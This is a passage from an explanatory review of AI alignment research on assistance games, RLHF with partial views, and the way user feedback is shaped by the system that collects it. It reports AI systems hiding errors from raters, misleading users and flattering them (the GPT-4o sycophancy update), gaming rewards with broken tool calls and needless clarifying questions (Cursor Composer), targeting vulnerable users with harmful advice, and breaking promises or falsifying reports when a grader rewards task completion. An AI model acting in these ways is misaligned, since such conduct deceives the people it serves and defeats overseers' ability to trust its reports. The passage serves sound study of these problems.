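However, someone had to think of the sign error in advance. Carey points out that no machine can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values. Designers will have to use approximations, and any error those approximations leave out can cause the same failure.

Better models of human choice are another option. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models that allow for people's attitudes to risk or their tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of choice led to large errors in the inferred objective, but a more accurate model reduced them. This suggests that partial improvements can be worthwhile despite the worst-case results. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model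 of choice from data but ran into considerable practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate don't expect any model to be free of errors, except perhaps in very narrow tasks.

When several objectives remain plausible, a machine can also choose between them more carefully. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that a deliberately chosen reward function can work better than an arbitrary one that fits the feedback, and that the best choice may not be one that fits. The flight assistant's averaged objective is one example, since it led to the middle flight, which neither price nor time alone would recommend. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* gives a way to measure how much performance a machine could lose by choosing the wrong candidate. These methods help when the feedback is too weak to identify the true objective, but not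 when wrong assumptions have already excluded it.

A machine can check for excluded objectives by testing how well its best explanation fits the person's behavior. The coffee robot's best estimate gives each medium order a probability of about one third. If that were right, the chance of at least 20 mediums in 21 orders would be about one in 250 million. An ordinary posterior doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the candidates with each other, and the best of several poor explanations can still have a probability close to 100%. The robot also has to compare its predictions with what the person does, and it needs a safe fallback when they don't match, such as going back to obeying orders, as Milli and colleagues' robot does.

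A poor fit also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The coffee robot's designers could add a feature for medium cups, or they could assume that the owner says "medium" out of habit and would actually prefer a large. Both changes can explain the orders equally well, but they lead the robot to serve different sizes. To choose between them, the designers need a view about when people mean what they say.

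## What happens when the person sees less than the machine

A machine with the right objective and an accurate model of the person can still have a reason to act without asking if it knows something the person doesn't. In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows, but real assistants read files, logs and web pages that their users never open. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues therefore let each side see only part of the situation. The person is still rational and shares one objective with the machine.

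### Who sees what

The game starts in a random state, which includes the person's preferences. The person and the machine each observe something about the state, and neither sees the other's observation. As in the original game, the machine then acts, switches itself off or waits for the person's decision. The payoff depends on the state and on whether the action happens.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the machine has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The person sees only the version, and the machine sees only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

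| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. A person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so they stop it. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they allow it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

These decisions are right when the code is modern. When it is legacy, the person stops it on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. Waiting is then worth −0.5 on average, while running the code at once is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1. In the optimal pair of policies, the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

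Changing who sees what changes the best plan:

| Person sees | Machine sees | Best plan for the machine | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Code type | Run legacy code, wait with modern code | 1.75 |
| Version | Nothing | Always wait | 1 |
| Version and code type | Code type | Always wait | 2 |
| Version | Version and code type | Never wait | 2 |

Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, always waiting is optimal if the machine's observation adds nothing to what the person's observation reveals about the state, and that the machine never needs to wait if the person's observation adds nothing to the machine's. So the machine has a reason to bypass a rational person only when it has relevant information that the person lacks, because without that information the person is, for the machine's purposes, much like an unreliable one.

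The person's payoff in the game is higher when the machine bypasses them, but Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what the person cares about. A machine with a mistaken objective could also act alone on information that nobody else has, and the person could not easily distinguish this from a case where being bypassed benefits them.

### More information, less deference

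It might seem that better-informed people would get more deference. A variant of the file example shows that they can get less. The operating system is now equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the machine sees whether the code is type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person sees only the first digit of the version. They allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on the other two, because the code's average value across those two is negative. The machine does best by always waiting, which gives an average payoff of 1.

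Now the person sees the full version number. They can allow the code on version 1.1, where running it is worth +0.5 on average, and stop it only on version 1.0. This rule works for type B, which would do serious damage on 1.0, but gives the wrong result for type A on both versions. The machine therefore runs type A without asking and waits for the person's decision only with type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the machine waits half as often.

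Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less. Suppose an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a program, which always helps a novice but can harm an expert's work if there are few bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, because acting is worth 2 on average and waiting only 1.75.

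When the person and the machine act optimally as a pair, giving either one more information never lowers their average payoff. It can change how they should divide decisions, so the machine may need to wait for the person more often or less often. A developer who gives overseers better tools might therefore find that the agent asks for approval less often, even though the overseers are better off.

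Messages have similar effects. Suppose the machine is in one of three situations that only it can see, and the right decision also depends on something only the person can see. Two of the situations each occur 1% of the time, and a wrong decision in either can lose 1,000 points. In the third, common situation, a wrong decision loses about one point.

| Different messages the machine can send | What the machine does | How often it waits | Average payoff |
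|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always waits | 100% | 7.5 |
| Two | Reports which rare situation it is in, and acts alone in the common one | 2% | 9.9 |
| Three | Reports every situation and always waits | 100% | 10.4 |

With two messages, the machine uses both where the person's decision matters most. (These figures raise one of the paper's payoffs slightly. With the printed payoffs, a machine with two messages could do equally well by always waiting, which the proof overlooks.)

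The machine defers to the person again once it can report everything it has seen. If the person can report everything to the machine instead, the machine never needs to wait for the person. Reports from the machine to the person are the useful kind for a safety engineer, though a complete report on a long task may be more than anyone can read.

These results describe ideal players in a single round, where human feedback carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such payoffs occur in practice.

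### When an assistance-game agent shuts down as it should

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt look for conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down whenever it should. By their definition, it should shut down whenever shutdown has the higher expected value, given what the person has observed. They prove that the agent does so under four conditions:

1. The agent's observations tell it exactly what the person values.
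2. The agent's own decision settles whether it shuts down.
3. The person never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. The agent knows everything that the person has observed.

Carey and Everitt say that these assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances. The first is the least realistic, because assistance games assume that the machine is uncertain about what people value, and behaviour alone may never resolve that uncertainty. The second fails if the agent has handed work to other agents that keep running. It is also hard to meet if a sudden stop would be dangerous, as with a system controlling an electricity network. The third fails if people are overcautious.

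The fourth fails in the file example because the machine can't see the version number. A software agent with access to the user's whole screen might nearly meet it, but the user will usually know relevant things that never appear there.

An agent that met the first and fourth conditions would know everything the person knows, so it would not need to wait for instructions. The theorem therefore guarantees shutdown at the right times, which is weaker than obedience. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent must find out which of three options a person prefers. It can distort the person's report and then correct for the distortion, which earns it slightly more than following an honest report. But if the agent is wrong about how the distortion works, its expected result is −2/3. An agent that leaves the person alone and follows the report gets +2/3 either way.

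### Hiding information to help

An assistant may also gain by controlling what the person sees. In another of Garber and colleagues' games, the person infers nothing from the machine's decision to wait. They earn 1/3 on average when they can see which of three situations they are in, and 1/2 when they can see only whether it is the worst one. A machine that controlled the display would therefore show them less.

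Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied when an assistant that fully shares the person's goals would interfere with what the person observes. They count an action as interference if another action would have the same effects and reward but give the person more information.

In the paper's main example, a person asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant can see which versions work with the person's other software. It can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose the list has six versions and two of them work (invented numbers). Someone who picks at random from the full list has a one in three chance of getting a version that works. If the assistant removes the other four, the person always gets one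 that works, even without knowing that the assistant changed the list. In this example, every optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant involves the assistant removing versions.

The shorter list hides the incompatible versions, but anyone who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes if the definition of interference also counts what the person can infer from the assistant's policy. They also prove that a person who knows the policy can form calibrated beliefs despite the interference, so they avoid calling it deception. In practice, users rarely know an assistant's policy, and they may mistake a filtered list for a complete one.

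The assistant doesn't need to interfere in this way if it has no private information, or if it can tell the person everything without any drawback. In the second case, it could leave the list alone and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant can also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone choosing between two computers for a job cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If neither computer is built for graphics chips, their choice reveals only the preference about brands. If the assistant falsely presents one of them as built for graphics chips, it learns the preference that matters and can use it in later choices on the person's behalf. This is much harder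 to defend than a filtered list, since the person makes a decision based on a false description. The assistant can ask about the preference instead if the two can communicate freely in both directions.

The last incentive comes from human error. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show either the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Suppose the person is noisily rational with β = 1:

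- With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. The person picks it 98.2% of the time and earns 3.93 on average.
- With the manual, the person picks the better setting 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. They earn 3.86 on average.

The summary works better because a noisily rational person becomes careless when they learn that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying people are more likely to misread a long manual. This is plausible, but their formula doesn't include length or difficulty. A real person who knew which setting was better would probably use it.

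Interference also destroys information. In a simulation with five products, the person saw one half of each product's value, and the assistant saw the other half for some of them. The assistant could hide products before the person chose. When it had no private information, hiding any product lowered the average payoff. As it saw more, the best number of products to hide rose, up to a point. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the person.

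### Feedback from people who see only the log

The assistant in these games hides information only when that makes the outcome better for the person, but RLHF can reward hiding information even when that makes the outcome worse. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the case where raters see only part of what a system did in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened from the visible record, then judges the result by its average value under that belief. Under this assumption, ordinary RLHF favours the policy whose results look best to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons.

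In their example, an agent installs a driver, worth 1, and then tries to install a second program. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages, and the rater considers a hidden failure worse than an open one by r points. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater gives a probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the possibility that the agent stopped after the driver. An open failure looks like 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden one looks like 1 − h(5 + r), which is better than −4 whenever

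h < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 5, hiding errors pays whenever the rater's suspicion is below 50%. If r is 0, it pays unless the rater is certain that there was a hidden failure. With r = 5 and a 60% chance that the installation succeeds (invented values), the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value if h = 20% | Apparent value if h = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors | 5 | 5 | 5 |
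| Hide errors | 3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Lang and colleagues call the result with the trusting rater deceptive inflation, because the policy scores better by making raters overestimate it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that raters don't underestimate it. Lang and colleagues prove that if the state fully determines what the rater sees, and RLHF picks a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the chosen policy must show at least one of these failures.

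Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always fix the problem. In another example, a program's installer normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. The agent can also print a long log that proves success, but the rater dislikes long logs, so a success is then worth only 4. With an 80% chance of success, the quiet installation is worth 3.8 on average and the one with the long log is worth 3. If the rater thinks a silent log is more than 60% likely to mean success, RLHF favours skipping the installation and letting the rater assume it worked. Below 60%, it favours the long log. It never favours the quiet installation, the best option, because doing nothing produces the same silent log with no risk of a visible failure.

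Emmons and colleagues give a similar installation task in which an optimal assistant reveals errors instead of hiding them. Logging is off at the start, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the person should not run it and gets 0. With a log, they run it only when the installation has worked and get 0.5 on average. The assistant turns logging on because it is rewarded for the result of the person's decision, rather than for making a good impression on a rater, as a policy trained by RLHF is.

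Lang and colleagues also tried correcting RLHF by modelling what the rater sees and believes. In four small tests with a simulated rater, the corrected version found the best policy three times and ordinary RLHF never did. However, they attribute one of the three successes to luck, and they gave the corrected version the rater's exact beliefs, which developers wouldn't have for real people. Even with perfect knowledge of those beliefs, some gaps remain. In the driver example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from comparisons how much the rater minds the suppression itself.

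Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues, in which language models also developed deceptive behaviour of this kind when trained on feedback from evaluators with partial views or limited time. One practical response is to have raters check the complete record for some outputs and combine these slower judgements with quicker ones based on partial views. Raters could also question the system about the parts they can't see, but they would need some way to tell whether its answers were true.

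## Whether feedback stays good evidence once the system influences it

Even a rater who sees the complete record can give poor evidence if the system has changed what they think or want. An assistant that learns from its users also chooses what to ask them, how to phrase its answers and what they read before they rate it, so their feedback partly reflects the assistant's own behaviour.

### When an agent gains by steering the evidence

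*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses an agent that assigns probabilities to several objectives and updates them from what people tell it. In the paper's example, the agent gives a 50% probability to an objective that counts cakes and 50% to one that counts deaths. It can ask which objective is right before choosing whether to bake one cake or cause three deaths.

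If the agent asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. Its current objective values each cake and each death at 0.5, so the cake is worth 0.5, the deaths are worth 1.5, and asking is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. The mistake is to judge future actions by present values. If the agent judges each outcome by the objective it will hold at that point, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks.

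Correcting this mistake doesn't completely remove the incentive. Suppose the agent can predict that people will say "cake", but keeps both probabilities at 50% until it hears them say so. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would accept a loss of up to 1.5 to get the answer. Armstrong lists ways an advanced agent could get the answers it wants: asking leading questions, carefully choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, or using bribes and threats.

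The incentive comes from being able to predict which way the probabilities will move. Armstrong therefore requires that, for every objective u and every action a,

E[probability of u after a] = probability of u now

The agent can still learn a lot under this rule. Asking may move its probability for cakes to 0 or 1, but it must consider both results equally likely beforehand, so the average stays at 0.5.

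The rule also has to hold given any other fact. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it should make cakes or some other item. It can make three of one but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without feedback, it will make three of the easier item, so it expects to make 1.5 of the right item on average. If a reliable source is about to reveal that the harder item is the right one, the agent will make only one and expects 1. Its average probability for cakes is 50% either way, but it gains by not listening. Armstrong's full condition also rules this out, but he acknowledges that nobody knows how to build an agent that satisfies it, and that it may be too strict to be useful.

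An agent automatically meets the basic condition if it treats the right objective as a fact that its actions can't change and updates by Bayes' rule. Assistance games work this way. Suppose 90% of people answer "yes" to a leading question, whatever they want. An agent that knows this learns nothing from a "yes" and gains nothing by asking. An agent that wrongly assumes people answer correctly 90% of the time would respond to a "yes" by raising its probability that "yes" is the right answer from 50% to 90%. This second agent has no motive to ask leading questions, but any it happens to ask will mislead it.

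Armstrong also adapted utility indifference to agents whose objectives people replace. As with the shutdown button, compensating the agent removes any reason for it to block or speed up the change. However, before a switch from objective u to objective v, the agent will sacrifice anything valuable under v for a tiny gain in u.

For a system trained to maximise ratings, a thumbs-up is the goal itself rather than evidence about the goal, so a rating obtained by flattery counts as much as any other.

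### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

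The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, fresher data and the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the effect because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with an update trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

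The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that has learned to please users should do well in them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts.

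In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. A few days later, it also promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

### What companies disclose about training on live users

Researchers at Meta and Cursor have published more detail about their methods. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a general assistant on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, and its *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind its AI characters. Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) covers a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and its *Improving Composer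 through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) covers the company's coding agent.

| Product | Signal from users | New versions | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | Love reactions | Two experimental versions | Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety; a penalty for moving far from the original model |
| Meta's AI characters | Whether the user replies within ten minutes; thumbs-up | Eight between July 2024 and April 2025 | Main reward from trained annotators; safety filters; seven-day trials |
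| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | – |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to the agent's work | As often as every five hours | Tests before each release; monitoring |

Updating a model this quickly was unusual in 2025. Cursor's engineers wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or labels from paid workers and released a new model every few months.

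Live feedback works well in Cursor Tab. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. A programmer can usually judge a short suggestion on the spot, and the tool has little opportunity to change what the programmer wants.

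Composer, Cursor's agent for longer tasks, found two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. These questions look just like ones that come from the useful doubt that assistance games are meant to produce. A system's questions are therefore weak evidence that it is uncertain about its objective, unless its developers know what it gains by asking.

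Jackson and colleagues fixed both faults. They argue that cheating is harder in live use, because people who need working code are less likely than a benchmark to let it pass. This is plausible for code that fails, but Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and many users liked the fault in the GPT-4o case.

Meta's experiment with Love reactions measured the trade-off directly. Users leave these reactions on about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict them and gave it a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In live trials, the lower weight increased Love reactions by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. The models also became more bubbly, and optimizing too strongly for the reward produced farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

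Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on Love reactions rose, and safety scores fell with both weights. Han and colleagues still say in their introduction that they achieved the 28% increase while maintaining helpfulness and safety. Their reward model also tended to penalise appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. Before they optimised any model for Love reactions, the reward model's average scores for ten models correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live reaction rate. A reward model can therefore predict feedback very accurately even when that feedback is an incomplete guide to what helps users.

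Nie and colleagues found user signals so noisy that they used them only to help select training examples. For the main reward, trained annotators compared answers and ranked them by how engaging they were. The project's stated goal was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight released versions did, with the best increasing engagement depth by 19.4%. The annotators provided a cleaner signal, but their rankings didn't test whether more engagement was good for users.

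### Learning which users to mislead

Company trials report averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of harm with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, Llama talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained Llama on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the process.

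They used about 128,000 opening situations in four kinds of task. At first, every simulated user could be influenced to reward harmful behaviour:

| Task | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling |
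| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made the therapy task more realistic by letting most users reward good advice. Only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave appropriate advice to the other 98% but encouraged the harmful wishes of the vulnerable 2%. It also learned to target these users when their descriptions differed from other users' in a way that did not reveal gullibility.

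Training favours this because it gets the highest average score. Suppose, for illustration, that each user gives +1 for the kind of answer they like and −1 for the other kind. Giving everyone good advice scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and encouraging everyone scores −0.96. Giving each group the kind it likes averages 1. A developer watching the average would see an improvement of only 0.04 over good advice for everyone. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also found no difference between the targeting model and the original.

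Reading the models' reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained models write out their reasoning, it almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being.

Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harm, and they concede that the task about risky actions was unrealistic. So their experiment can't establish how many real users would give such ratings, though it does show that the number needn't be large.

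### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards and then doing that. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, this model behaves just like one that has learned the intended objective.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its users when their preferences differ. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader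 over the users. The documents have to describe both preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too.

They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that left out safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

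A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Training stage | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
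| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing doubled the early model's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late model's by about 68. The result was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. Developers who saw only the 9% would have considered the late model much more honest than the early one.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests. The o3 run didn't use live ratings, so the study doesn't show that user feedback has the same effect.

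This matters for systems that people correct through feedback. If developers penalise such a model for lying, it may learn only that this grader checks for lies. The feedback would then improve its predictions about the grader without changing how it behaves when it expects no grader.

### Past, present or future wishes

Honest ratings don't settle the matter if the system has changed what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the usual mathematics to cover this. Russell is one of the authors. In an assistance game, the person's objective θ is fixed. Here θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it can change at every step:

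T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′ after the system takes action a. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good under one and bad under another. Before the system can add up rewards, someone has to decide which θ's reward function to use at each step.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, three rounds give these totals:

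| Whose wishes count | Show the theories every time | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Past: Bob at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Present: Bob at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Future: Bob at the end | 300 | 0 |

If a system has the seemingly natural objective of serving Bob's present wishes, his later approval outweighs his first objection after three rounds. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to that of recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time.

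Having the system serve Bob's future wishes is worse, because it gains by converting him even in a single round. Ordinary RLHF resembles this option because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a high rating by persuading them.

Serving past wishes protects Bob in this case, but it can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and will win him back if he starts to change his mind. Periodic retraining may not help, since Bob would express the same preference again. People can also come to hate what they once wished for. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

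A system can sometimes be right to change people's preferences. If we replace the conspiracy theories with difficult novels that a student learns to love, the same numbers would fit a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone can't always determine which changes are desirable. They compared eight objectives, including one based on how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Each either encouraged unwanted influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical.

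### Delayed ratings, outside judges and limits on influence

OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction would catch some of these problems. In the booking task, a user who rates the assistant on the day of the trip knows whether there is a ticket, so lying about it no longer improves the rating. But a user whom the assistant has talked out of travelling may never find out that the booking tool failed. Bob would give the system a good rating however long it waited to ask him.

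Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems that plan further ahead. A longer horizon can reveal the harm of clickbait, which gets attention now but loses trust later. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions, that a system serving whatever the person wants at each moment will change the person if its horizon is long enough and the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original one. Delayed ratings therefore work best when the harm becomes obvious with time and the person's standards stay the same.

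Long-term signals, such as whether users return, are also harder to use. Han and colleagues warn that they are much harder to predict from individual answers than Love reactions are. Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about coding agents, where they expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback because users will judge a finished result.

Outside judges have one clear advantage over users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on most annotators, and Williams and colleagues found that a judge's mistakes can let a model learn harmful behaviour. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data and tried several sets of instructions, none of which was clearly best. In the booking task, this filtering could stop the model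 from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political tasks, the judge could recognise the trained model's answers as harmful, but training only on the borderline answers it had let through was enough to teach the harmful behaviour.

They also tried mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, but it made the model look better on benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

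Once a judge's verdicts are used in training, the model is trained to satisfy that judge too. Developers should therefore keep some judges out of training and use their verdicts only to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's expert testers had this role in April 2025, and some of them noticed that something was wrong. Such judges are useful only if the company is willing to delay a release that its users like.

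The third remedy is to limit the system's influence. The strictest rule that Carroll and colleagues consider requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the system can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing. A more permissive rule allows influence if every version of the person that the system could bring about considers the result at least as good as having no system. This would permit lessons that a student welcomes both before and after taking them. It would forbid showing Bob conspiracy theories, because the original Bob objects, but it would also forbid the difficult novels if the student disliked them at first.

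Both rules require predicting how people would have changed without the system, which is hard for a product they use every day. The rules are easiest to apply to narrow tools such as code completion, which don't need to change anyone's preferences. Tutors and therapy chatbots exist partly to change people, so their designers have to decide which changes are improvements, and can't leave that decision to ratings from people the system has already changed.

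## Whether the system's stated uncertainty can be trusted

A system that defers because it is uncertain needs to be uncertain by about the right amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy signal of how much its customer values an action, which varies from customer to customer. A designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to wait for the customer by having it treat the signal as noisier than it is. But the interaction is most valuable, on average, when the spread of the robot's belief equals that of the correct posterior. Too little doubt makes the robot hard to correct, and too much makes it less useful, with a greater loss when it has more actions to choose from.

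### The price of misplaced confidence

Suppose the earlier action, worth +5 or −10, actually has an 80% chance of the good outcome, and the person decides wrongly 10% of the time. Acting alone is worth 2 on average, and waiting for the person to decide is worth 3.4. A machine that puts the chance at 98% calculates 4.7 for acting and 4.39 for waiting, so it acts. It gets 1.4 less per decision on average than it would by waiting, and it can't detect this loss from its own calculation.

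The machine doesn't need an exact probability. With this person, it waits at any probability between about 18% and 95%. Above that range it acts alone, and below it the machine switches itself off and earns 0 instead of 3.4. If the person errs 25% of the time, the range shrinks to between 40% and 86%. Errors in the machine's probability are therefore harmless here in the middle of the scale, but an error near certainty can remove its reason to defer.

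Good calibration doesn't guarantee deference, since a machine that was rightly 98% sure would still act alone. Calibration is a safety requirement mainly for designs that rely on uncertainty to produce deference. It matters less for a design like Nayebi's, which has a separate deference term.

### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The result depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

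The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower is better. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the machine's stated probability, q, and it is smallest when q = p. A score that honest probabilities optimise is called a proper scoring rule.

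Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed actions are good, and three machines state probabilities for them:

| What the machine states | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 98% for every action | 0.18 | 0.192 |
| 80% for every action | 0 | 0.160 |
| 96% for 75 actions, of which 72 are good, and 32% for the other 25, of which 8 are good | 0 | 0.083 |

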